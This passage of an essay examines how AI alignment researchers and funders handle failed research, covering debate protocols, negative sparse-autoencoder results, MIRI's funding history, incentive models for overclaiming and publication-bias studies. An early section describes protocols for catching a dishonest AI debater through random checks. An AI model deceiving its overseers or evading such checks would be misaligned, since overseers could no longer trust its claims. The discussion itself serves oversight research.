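In October 2026 the same three and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The second debater can either show that the argument depends too delicately on single claims, in which case the first debater loses, or pick one of the claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters. If the argument passes the first test but its conclusion is false, each random choice lands on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so the chance of catching the lie over d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 claims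 per round, three rounds and a ρ of 4, this is one in 64, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose a liar. Checking every claim would mean looking at 970,299 of them. Unlike its predecessor, the protocol works on every question, not just on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. Progress on more delicate arguments would therefore need another assumption about the judge, or a way to exploit the limits of a dishonest debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) questioned the need for two debaters, pointing out that debate relies on the two AIs being equally capable and on one of them being truthful. They designed methods for checking a single AI, one of which requires that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers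 are wrong. According to Li and colleagues, this requirement is a special case of their own condition.

Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that the arguments a judge can still trust are those in which random checks would find the flaw. Six years later, theorists have more or less proved this by showing that the best possible black-box protocol is a well-chosen random check. Somebody might have reached the same theorems without the 2020 report, since others already knew about the general difficulty, but a report that said only that debate was disappointing could hardly have led to them.

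### When numbers carry the verdict

Experimenters can report failure more easily. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on sparse autoencoders, a method in which the team and much of its field had invested heavily. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people recognise.

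Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model to compare the features with. The team therefore reasoned that if the method was ever going to serve ambitious purposes, it should already be useful for something. They tested it on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that were not in the training data. They trained on 4,046 examples and used 3,850 of a different kind for the hardest test. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity.

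The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One using about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. The team wondered whether the test had been unfair to the autoencoders and retrained them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. It then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It kept them as a tool, since they had helped to find faults in the dataset, and said it might return to the research if somebody made significant progress on their main weaknesses.

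The team did not think one failed task was enough to justify the change, and also relied on similar results from elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match several of the apparent successes. The two projects shared two researchers, so they were not fully independent. A companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing after a hard search for a better baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) later tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

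A theorist can copy much of this approach, though not the 3,850 examples. The DeepMind team decided what the method should be able to do before testing it, and a theorist can likewise name in advance a problem that a new concept should make easier. The equivalent of the linear probe is an older, simpler idea. If a new theory of agency explains some puzzle, for example, the theorist can check whether ordinary probability theory explains it just as well. Theorists can also describe the most favourable version they tried of the idea, as the team did with its retraining, so that defenders can't simply reply that it never got a fair chance.

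### Two attempts to make such reports normal

In machine learning, the effort began with a paper that Ryan Lowe co-wrote as a doctoral student. It described a neural network he had helped build to score chatbots' replies, and it won an award. Lowe had also tested the network on another dataset, where it did badly, but he left that result out of the paper. Others later found that the network preferred short replies even when they made no sense. In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, Lowe admitted that he had been telling colleagues for some time that he wouldn't use it. He had put off correcting the paper because he did not want to run rigorous new tests, and informal evidence seemed too weak to publish.

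He and others set up a website, ML Retrospectives, where researchers could post short, informal reflections on their own papers. Only an author of the original paper could submit one, and nobody formally reviewed the submissions. A workshop called *Retrospectives* followed in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its organisers asked each writer what readers of the original paper should now know that it does not contain.

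Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* that participants worried that admitting mistakes would hurt junior researchers. The participants suggested that senior people should go first, or that conferences should ask the winners of best-paper awards, who have less to lose. They also discussed making retrospectives compulsory, but expected that many researchers would resent the rule and do the bare minimum. By the third workshop, ML Retrospectives' *ML-RSA @ NeurIPS 2020* (2020), the organisers had shifted the focus to surveys and analyses of whole subfields. They said they did this because of the enormous number of AI papers, so it isn't clear whether they were also short of retrospectives.

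Dana Carney inspired psychology's Loss-of-Confidence Project by publicly saying she no longer believed her own well-known result about "power poses". *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's open call for researchers to explain why they no longer trusted one of their published findings. The finding had to be new and central to the paper, the trouble had to lie mainly in the theory or method, and the author had to take responsibility for it. Contributors became co-authors of the resulting article.

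The public response was enthusiastic, and the project's website had about 4,700 page views. Six statements arrived between December 2017 and July 2018, and seven more after the organisers circulated a draft and reopened the call. Rohrer wrote for Social Science Space (2021) that almost everybody had agreed the project was urgently needed, but "barely anybody submitted".

The organisers also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of the cases they described were public. About 38 respondents (12%) had a case that would have met the project's strict rules, nearly three times the number of statements the project received. Most respondents came from online groups interested in such questions, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

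Among those who had kept quiet, 68% did not feel sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% were worried about their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% mentioned how other people would see them. If theorists are similar, many would be more willing to report a failure in a format that let them say they were only 60% sure. The project's rule about responsibility would suit theorists less well, because they can work competently on a sensible long shot and still fail, and they should not have to confess to a mistake in order to report it.

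### Rewriting an admission

Here is an invented announcement of a familiar type: "After careful thought, we have decided to wind down our research on safe composition, which did not develop as we had hoped. We learned a great deal and are excited to apply these lessons to our next project." The same researchers could have written this instead:

> In our March 2024 proposal, we promised "a test that each component of an AI system can pass on its own, such that any system built from passing components is safe". We did not find one, and we are nearly certain that no test of the components' separate outputs can do this. We first tried to limit the harm that each output could do alone. When that failed, we tested components in pairs. Both approaches fail for the same reason. Suppose one component outputs a random string of bits, and another outputs a harmful message but flips each bit where the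 random string has a one. Each output alone is pure noise, but anyone with both can recover the message. A test that examines one output at a time can't distinguish this pair from two harmless noise generators. Testing pairs doesn't help, because three components can split a message so that any two of their outputs still look like noise. This trick is standard in cryptography, and we should have found it in the first month, but we didn't notice it until month fourteen. We are about 60% confident that tests of the components' inner workings would fail too, but we spent only six weeks on those. We did prove that if the components share no information, including random numbers, a tester can calculate how they will behave together from how each behaves alone (see the appendix). Two people worked on this for sixteen months and spent £240,000 of a £300,000 grant. We would try again if somebody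 found a practical way to verify that two trained components share no hidden information.

A report like this takes about a page. A cryptographer could check the third paragraph in a few minutes, and a reader who finds the 60% figure too pessimistic can see that it rests on only six weeks of work. The admission about month fourteen is uncomfortable, but a funder can learn from it that talking to a cryptographer early would have saved about a year.

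Agendas often end without a counterexample or a proof, when the team stops making progress. The team can then describe the smallest problem it could not solve. ARC has done something similar while its agenda is still active by publishing tiny networks that it can't yet explain. Anyone who thinks ARC has missed something can try to explain one.

### Checks that take a day

A grantmaker can do a fair amount to test such a report without being a specialist. The first step is to compare its aims with those in the original proposal. If the proposal promised a test for whole systems and the report describes "a better understanding of composition", the aim has changed. The proposal may also be so vague that almost any outcome would fit it, which is partly the funder's fault.

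A grantmaker can call a former collaborator, which takes perhaps an hour. The best person to call is someone who worked on the project and has since left, because they know what happened and depend less on the people who wrote the report. Matolcsi's posts about ARC show how much such a person may have to say. Before mentioning the report's version, the grantmaker can ask where the work got stuck and when people first suspected it. Former colleagues can be loyal or bitter, so a difference between the two accounts is a reason to ask more questions, not proof of dishonesty.

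The most informative check is to ask an outside expert to read the report and explain the obstacle in their own words, with a new example. In the invented case, a cryptographer would probably reply that this is secret sharing and describe a version with five components. If two suitable experts can't restate the obstacle, the report probably doesn't contain one. The check doesn't establish that the obstacle is real, since people can restate a false claim. A day is also too short to catch subtle errors, like the one in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem.

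### When the details must stay private

Some researchers, such as those at MIRI, can't publish where their work failed because they believe the details could help people build dangerous AI. They can still publish most of the rest, including the hours, money and number of people involved and their confidence about the cause, because these reveal very little about the method. They can usually also describe the original aim in general terms.

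For the part left out of the public report, the funder and the researchers could agree on a reviewer to read the private material under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer would publish answers to a few questions fixed beforehand: whether notes from the time support the account of what the team tried, whether there is a specific obstacle and the reviewer can restate it to the team's satisfaction, and whether the stated cause seems likely and how sure the reviewer is. The team could also leave the full report with the reviewer and set a date to reconsider whether it still needs to be secret.

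This would help the funder much more than the field. It could show that the money paid for serious work and that the team had a good reason to stop. But outsiders would have to trust the reviewer instead of the team, and in a small field it may be hard to find someone who is both competent and independent. The obstacle would also stay hidden from anyone who might have found a way around it, and another team could spend years before running into it.

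## What happened to funding after failures were admitted

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, was deciding how much to give. It asked four technical advisers, including Christiano, and eight outside academics to assess recent work in agent foundations that MIRI considered among its best. One of the five results, on logical induction, was still confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, heard about it in person and wrote their own reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda might make AI safer.

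Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared all of it together to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. It therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years.

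Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a bad review was weak evidence that the work had made little progress. Open Philanthropy warned that it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

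Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributed a much larger grant to MIRI largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had firmer grounds for thinking the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. By then MIRI had begun the programme that it later gave up. Although a public result had largely earned MIRI the grant, the money was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on research that outsiders would never see.

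Open Philanthropy published much less about its reasons for funding MIRI after MIRI made most of its research private. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and the 2020 announcement each explain the grant in about a paragraph. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that the combined judgements of a committee had set the amounts. These two grants made up about 70% of the money it gave MIRI from 2016 to 2020, and neither announcement mentions a condition for renewal.

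### MIRI's income before and after the admission

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million over three years |
| February 2019, with more added in November | Open Philanthropy | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million over two years |
| December 2020, in the post that admitted failure | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $563,000 |
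| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $4.4 million |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors, with matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million, against a target of $6 million |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |

The table leaves out some smaller grants, such as $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to help programmers move into AI safety. MIRI (2020) at first credited $1.46 million of that year's large grant to Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then dropped its partnership with Delo, and other funders supplied the money.

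The Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded MIRI $563,000 before MIRI published the admission, so it can't have been responding to the post, though it may have known privately what was coming. MIRI did not hold a fundraiser that winter, and wrote that it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. It could wait because Open Philanthropy was covering roughly 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

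Five months later, MIRI received two gifts worth more than everything Open Philanthropy had given. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, the larger gift came from an anonymous donor, who allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The gift could therefore cover between a third and nearly half of MIRI's spending while it gave up technical research as its main aim and turned to policy. MIRI did not run a fundraiser in that period, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve.

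When MIRI asked the public for money again, it fell well short of its target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from individual donors, more than two-thirds of it on or after Christmas Day, and $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI still called this the strongest fundraising result in its history. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to reach the target, and Moskovitz's $10 million followed soon after. The two gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

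### Neither a reward nor a punishment

Someone could argue from the table's entries up to May 2021 alone that honesty attracts funding. MIRI had admitted a large failure and had no new plan, but it still received about $20 million. This is decent evidence that the admission did not deter two rich supporters, but they probably had other reasons to give.

One factor was the price of cryptocurrency. Buterin gave 1,050 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, when each was worth about $4,170. A year earlier, ether cost around $200, and the same gift would have been worth about $210,000. The anonymous donor also gave cryptocurrency, which MIRI sold for about $5,200 per token. MIRI has noted that it tends to receive substantial support from cryptocurrency donors in boom years, and it suggested that a weak market may have reduced their giving in late 2025.

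Both donors had supported MIRI before the failed programme could have produced much. The anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in 2017, and Buterin had given more than $1 million in total, including a large donation the same year. Returning donors provided 62% of the individual donations in the 2025 fundraiser. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, said that it has a pool of money it can allocate fairly freely, and a sense that allies would pay for specific projects if it fell short. An organisation with allies like these risks much less by admitting a failure than one that has to persuade new donors each year.

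By 2026 donors were also paying for different work. MIRI planned to spend about $8 million that year, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on what it called research. Most of that research concerned how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's earlier failure may even have helped its appeal to donors, since a group that spent years on alignment research is more credible when it says progress is slow than one that never tried. Most theorists who admit failure are not running a campaign that the admission would support.

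The same table can support the opposite story, that MIRI lost its largest institutional funder because it admitted failure. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant covered two years, and the related grants listed on its website in mid-2025 included no later grant to MIRI. That list may be incomplete. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million, about $1.2 million more than the sum of its four general grants and the retraining grant. But MIRI's totals include matching money that a donor's gift attracted, so the difference need not be a later grant. Open Philanthropy's grant pages for MIRI don't explain what happened after 2021.

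MIRI's loss of the $4.38 million a year it had been getting from Open Philanthropy was considerable. The money it could spend from the two cryptocurrency gifts averaged less, about $3.6 million a year from 2021 to 2024.

In a later public argument about Open Philanthropy, one critic said that it would no longer fund many groups, including MIRI and the critic's own organisation. The critic blamed a fear of embarrassment and of awkward political associations rather than disappointing research. Someone else replied that Open Philanthropy had only two people making technical safety grants and funded few groups overall. MIRI also needed the money less after May 2021, and may not have asked for it. Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main donors, was still willing to give MIRI $10 million himself once it had a different strategy.

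Even if Open Philanthropy did stop funding MIRI because its research programme failed, it would not have been punishing MIRI for admitting the failure. A funder has good reason to give less after learning that a grantee's main project has failed, whoever reports the failure. Measuring how the admission itself affected funding would require comparing MIRI with a similar organisation that failed and did not disclose it. Such an organisation is hard to identify because its failure is not public.

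### Researchers without reserves

MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024 because MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in the research to keep supporting it. The team had not reported a failure. The leaders had first considered turning it into an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with money reserved for that purpose. One supporter of the team came to think independence would be healthier, since the researchers could set their own agendas and raise their own money.

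Abram Demski, whose work MIRI had listed among its highlights of 2020, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured any funding. The decision about his team's future, and then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. MIRI had enough in reserve for two years.

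Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) to apply for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations to AFFINE of $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. The total was less than 1% of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in that round. People close to the network considered the sums small, and the researchers still expected to apply separately.

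Some researchers did better under their own names. In the same round, the fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, evidently Sam Eisenstat's, and $202,000 for research led by James Payor. Both men had worked at MIRI, and half of the Eisenstat money was to go through it. Funding for these researchers therefore continued, but it reached them unevenly, and Demski received it only after a period without work.

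MIRI was slated to receive $1.6 million. Bourgon and Soares both served as evaluators that year, but their panel accounted for only $46,000 of that. Nearly all the rest came from a separate panel.

Richard Möhn, the independent researcher who left the field in 2020, had far less support to rely on. Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month, which had to cover his own social insurance. He then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund, and both turned him down. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $100,000 in the same year.

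These rejections are not evidence of how funders treat honesty, because Möhn published his account after receiving them. He thought his results had not been obviously good enough for Christiano to continue supporting him, and that he hadn't built good enough relationships with people who could have persuaded the funds of his potential. He lived in Kagoshima, far from most of those whose opinion mattered. His frankness doesn't seem to have made him unwelcome, since he coordinated applications for an AI safety research camp later that year. But he went back to software when his funding ran out, whereas MIRI's leaders could spend two years looking for a better plan after their main programme failed.

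### What funders do with disappointing grants

Funders of speculative work generally say they expect many failures. In a 2016 essay on what it called hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was open to work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the possible benefit was large enough. But a funder can accept that risk when making a grant and still never fund the recipient again if the project fails.

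The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains its process in unusual detail. Evaluators estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, revise their estimates after discussion, and enter them into a program that simulates different ways of dividing the money. Applicants get a boost in the calculation if they agree to take some of the money as a matching pledge, which they receive only if other donors also contribute. The fund's 2025 announcement described no comparable boost for reporting that earlier work had failed.

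Funders explain why they make grants much more often than they report the results. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains the reasoning for a round of 21 grants worth $875,150. Two years later, Sempere, an outsider, checked the results of that round and the previous one in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), rating 23 grants after a brief search for public information about each. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had done something similar.

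Eleven of the 23 grants had gone as well as expected or better, and six had gone worse. Sempere had too little information to judge the other six, which accounted for 36% of the money. He first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. He also found that people with experience in what they proposed to do had done significantly better. This suggested to him a system in which people first prove themselves without pay, which he thought had drawbacks. Möhn's case shows one of these drawbacks, which is that people who need the money to gain experience can't start that way.

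Sempere showed the individual verdicts to some members of the fund, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. He published only two as examples, one on a maker of videos about AI safety and one on a community centre in Moscow. Both grants had done at least as well as expected. He withheld the rest because he thought most of the grantees had probably taken sensible risks, and a public verdict might make them feel worse or lead others to treat them badly. His search had also been quick, and a mistake could seriously harm the person concerned.

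Leaving the fund's disappointing grants unnamed was considerate, and fair given how little information Sempere had. But a grantee who did report a failure would have stood out from five or more others who kept quiet. Sempere's review doesn't show whether the fund later treated any of these grantees differently.

### Evidence from outside alignment

Researchers in other fields have studied how admitting a mistake affects a scientist's reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that a finding, either their own or another researcher's, had failed to replicate. Those who imagined their own finding expected more damage to their reputation than the others expected for the other researcher. Participants also thought better of a researcher who admitted the error than of one who kept defending the finding.

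Alignment theorists probably also overestimate how much a failure damages their reputation, since they have no obvious reason to be better judges of what their colleagues think of them. The benefit of admitting an error is less certain to apply to them. In the scenarios, everyone already knew about the failed replication, so the researcher could only admit the problem or deny it. A theorist whose agenda has quietly stalled can also say nothing, which the study didn't test. Participants also rated a colleague's reputation in an imaginary case and made no funding decisions. A funder might admire someone's honesty and still prefer to support a project that is going well.

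Lu and colleagues (2013) studied scientists who had retracted a paper, comparing citations to their earlier work with citations to closely matched papers by other people. After a retraction, each earlier paper lost an average of 6.9% of its citations per year relative to the matched papers. When the scientists had reported the error themselves, there was no such loss.

This is encouraging, but people who report their own errors have usually made honest mistakes, whereas some of those exposed by others had committed fraud. Readers may have been reacting to the fraud, in which case an honest author whose mistake somebody else found might have lost little too. A retraction also concerns only one paper, and the author's other work can still be sound. If a theorist reports that a whole agenda has failed, citations to the earlier papers may drop because readers have understood the report. Turner,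 for example, would presumably be pleased if fewer people cited his theorems about optimal policies as evidence about trained AI systems.

The closest parallel involving a funder is No Lean Season, a programme run by the charity Evidence Action. It helped poor families in rural Bangladesh pay for one member to travel for work during the hungry months before the rice harvest. Earlier trials had looked very good, and in 2017 GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, named it a top charity. A larger trial that year found no sign that the programme led more people to migrate or raised their incomes. Evidence Action agreed with GiveWell in 2018 to stop seeking money for the programme, and closed it in 2019 after trouble with a local partner gave the charity another reason to stop.

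GiveWell praised how Evidence Action handled the bad news. It continued to recommend the charity's deworming programme, and in 2022 it recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million for another programme, which provides chlorine for drinking water. Admitting failure clearly did not ruin the relationship, and GiveWell's praise suggests that the admission may have strengthened it.

But GiveWell could read the trial results for itself, so it did not have to wonder, as a funder reading MIRI's 2020 statement did, whether the organisation had given up too early or had run a good programme badly without saying so. GiveWell could also support other programmes at Evidence Action that had their own evidence, and ARIA could move money from one part of Safeguarded AI to another. An independent theorist with a single agenda can't offer a funder this choice. The funder has to decide whether to back the same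 person on a new and untested idea, and the main evidence available is how well that person worked on the one that failed.

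## Why partial success is reported instead, and what that does to the field

An independent theorist whose only agenda has failed often has to describe it to a funder just as the grant is running out. Few would lie, but it is much easier to write a *partial-success report*, which presents side results or lessons as progress and does not say whether the researcher met the main aim. Every sentence in such a report can be true. A small model with invented numbers shows why someone might prefer a partial-success report to a failure report.

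Suppose an agenda has failed, and a grant renewal is worth 100 to the researcher. The funder renews 30% of grants when the researcher admits failure and 60% when the researcher reports partial success, which here is overclaiming. Somebody catches the overclaiming 10% of the time, which does 100 worth of damage to the researcher's reputation. An honest report is then worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, and overclaiming is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 50.

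Overclaiming is worth 60 − 100d, where d is the chance that somebody catches it. This equals the value of honesty, 30, only when d is 30%, so the chance of detection would have to triple. That would be difficult in conceptual research, where outsiders have so little to check. The funder could triple the penalty instead, but would then risk punishing sincere optimism. Soares, for example, seems to have believed his hopeful statement of December 2019, which looked wrong a year later.

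The funder could also renew more grants after honest failures. At a renewal rate of 50%, honesty and overclaiming are both worth 50. But the rate shouldn't go above 60%, because a researcher with real partial progress can expect 60 from reporting it accurately and would do better to declare failure if the rate were higher. The right rate is therefore between 50% and 60% with 10% detection, and between 30% and 60% with 30% detection. The first range is narrow given that nobody knows the true figures, and MIRI's income after its admission can't be used to estimate them because its donors had other reasons to give.

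Few researchers make this calculation, but optimistic reporting can become more common in a field even if nobody decides to mislead a funder. Suppose 100 candid people and 100 optimists work on one failing project after another and never change how they report. Leaving aside the few who get caught, 9 of the candid people and 36 of the optimists will still have grants after two renewals, so optimists will outnumber candid people four to one.

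### A hundred grants

Suppose a funder has made 100 grants, of which 20 led to real partial success and 80 failed. If 60 of the 80 researchers who failed overclaim, the funder receives 80 reports of partial success, and only a quarter are true. Catching one overclaim in ten removes six reports and raises the true share to 27%. Catching three in ten raises it only to 32%. Detection therefore helps much more by discouraging overclaims than by filtering them out.

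A funder who can't tell the reports apart and renews 60% of them will make 48 renewals, about 36 of them for agendas that failed. A more experienced funder will discount all such reports. If the renewal rate for partial success falls from 60% to 40%, overclaiming is worth only 30, so it is no longer worth more than honesty. But accurately reported modest progress is also worth less, 40 instead of 60, so the 20 researchers who told the truth about real progress lose a third of what they could expect because the other 60 overclaimed.

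Some of the 20 will respond by leaving for better-paid work, and others by describing their modest progress as a breakthrough. Both make the remaining reports less informative. Used-car markets can fail in a similar way, because buyers who can't recognise a good car offer an average price, so owners of good cars won't sell.

### Evidence from fields that can count

Researchers in other fields have measured what happens to disappointing results. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed up 221 survey experiments from 2002 to 2012. An American programme had run all of them for social scientists whose proposals passed peer review, and it kept a full list, including the studies that led to no paper. It also required samples large enough to detect an effect, so a null result didn't simply mean that the study was too small. Franco and her co-authors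 searched for papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found none.

About 60% of the experiments that supported the researchers' hypotheses were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and only 20% of those with null results, where most or all of the hypotheses were unsupported. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the experiments they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether they were published.

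Researchers had therefore filtered out most of the null results before any editor saw them. Alignment theorists can post on a forum without an editor's permission, but this evidently doesn't remove the problem if they themselves decide that a failure isn't worth writing up.

Twenty-six researchers explained in some detail why they hadn't written up their null results. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of publication, even if they found them interesting, and nine had turned to other projects. The remaining two had published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Franco and colleagues expected that reviewing a study's design before its results would help only partly, since so few null results are submitted to journals. They suggested that funders could penalize grantees who don't write up their work.

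When disappointing results are published, they are often described favourably. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron and colleagues screened 616 reports of medical trials published in December 2006 and kept the 72 whose main result was not statistically significant. Two readers checked each report for "spin", defined as presenting the treatment as beneficial despite that result, or distracting from the result, whatever the motive. They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and 50% of the main texts. The conclusions of 17 abstracts discussed only the treatment's effectiveness.

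A later review, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019), covered 93 reports from six leading journals and found that 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts still contained spin after peer review.

Such wording influences experts too. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment with 300 clinicians who had run, written up or reviewed trials. Each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not significant. The half who read a version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial than the other half did. A grantmaker who reads dozens of progress reports in a week is unlikely to be any less influenced by spin.

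These percentages can't simply be applied to alignment theory. A rater can compare a medical trial's conclusions with its main outcome, but conceptual agendas seldom name one, and the original proposals are often private or vague. There seems to be no comparable count for conceptual alignment research, and making one would require finding out what each project had promised. Sempere's ratings of 23 grants come closest, but they cover many types of project and measure how the work turned out, not how the grantees described it. The evidence from medicine and social science makes it likely that alignment reports lean towards good news, but doesn't show by how much.

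### A founder who wouldn't make up the numbers

Coordinal Research was an AI safety tooling company, not a theory project, but it depended on some of the same funders. It was building a platform where researchers could ask AI agents to repeat or vary an experiment and get back a report and a record of what the agents had done. The founder wound it down in 2026 and published a frank postmortem, disclosing that the company had raised $125,000, that its last big round of tests had cost about $30,000, and that a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it.

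One of the founder's regrets is not giving funders an estimate, in hundredths of a percentage point, of how much the project would reduce the risk of human extinction. The founder had thought such figures meaningless for alignment work and expected smart funders to see the point of the project without them, but they didn't. According to the postmortem, the founder "probably should have" made up the numbers anyway, but ego got in the way.

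The founder may be wrong about what would have helped. Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget in April 2026, citing too little research experience, and an impressive estimate would not have changed that experience. The regret is also about an application, not a report on finished work. But it shows how the incentive looks to someone who resisted it, and other applicants may well take the advice.

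The founder also wished that the company had started six to ten months earlier on results that outsiders could understand, such as its scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Its average score nearly tripled in a month once the founder focused on it. Pursuing such results early was probably good advice for a tooling company, since the scores gave it quick feedback and something to show funders. A theorist who wanted similar results might have to change the research question.

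### Wentworth's postmortem of the field

John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field had done that. He compared alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. Wentworth works on a mathematical theory of how minds form concepts, so he had a stake in the argument.

Wentworth's main explanation is a story about two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind ARC's example of the diamond in the vault. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter, but Bob feels that he has, and funders can see his results, so he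 continues. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on easy problems. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might still be the right ones, since the same selection would happen either way.

Wentworth added a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly wonders how anyone could learn what an AI knows without relying on accurate sensors. She sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, for example that the easier version will still be useful, or that future AIs will solve the hard part. If he is right, Carol will believe her own report of partial success, so a penalty for dishonesty won't change it.

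In Wentworth's story, Alice doesn't write a failure report either. She has learned exactly what the next person needs to know, but she takes it with her to another field. One commenter concluded that people should write up negative results, because otherwise everyone hears about Bob but not Alice. Another had recently stopped trying to produce as many papers as possible, and said they would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress.

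Wentworth assumed that most researchers were avoiding the hard problems and linked to arguments for this elsewhere. Many replies disputed this assumption. One defender of experimental work recalled the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that would never lead to real understanding. Those networks proved to be major progress, which suggests that people can advance on a hard problem without appearing to work on it. The same commenter thought that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing to AGI, yet AI is advancing alarmingly fast.

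Wentworth answered that every field produces a lot of bad work, but that in alignment the bad work also spread best. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which he said might be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time.

Another objection was that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong. Someone who refuses to be distracted may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that such persistence had done about as much damage as the search for easy problems, and pointed to the many agendas of 2018 that had made little progress since.

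Wentworth's remedy also drew criticism. He blamed recruitment through student clubs and wanted people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. One participant cited figures from MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, and replied that only about 20% of its recent scholars were undergraduates. In later reviews of the post, one critic said that much of what Wentworth complained about was a sensible preference for solvable problems. A more favourable reviewer found the account of Carol insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity.

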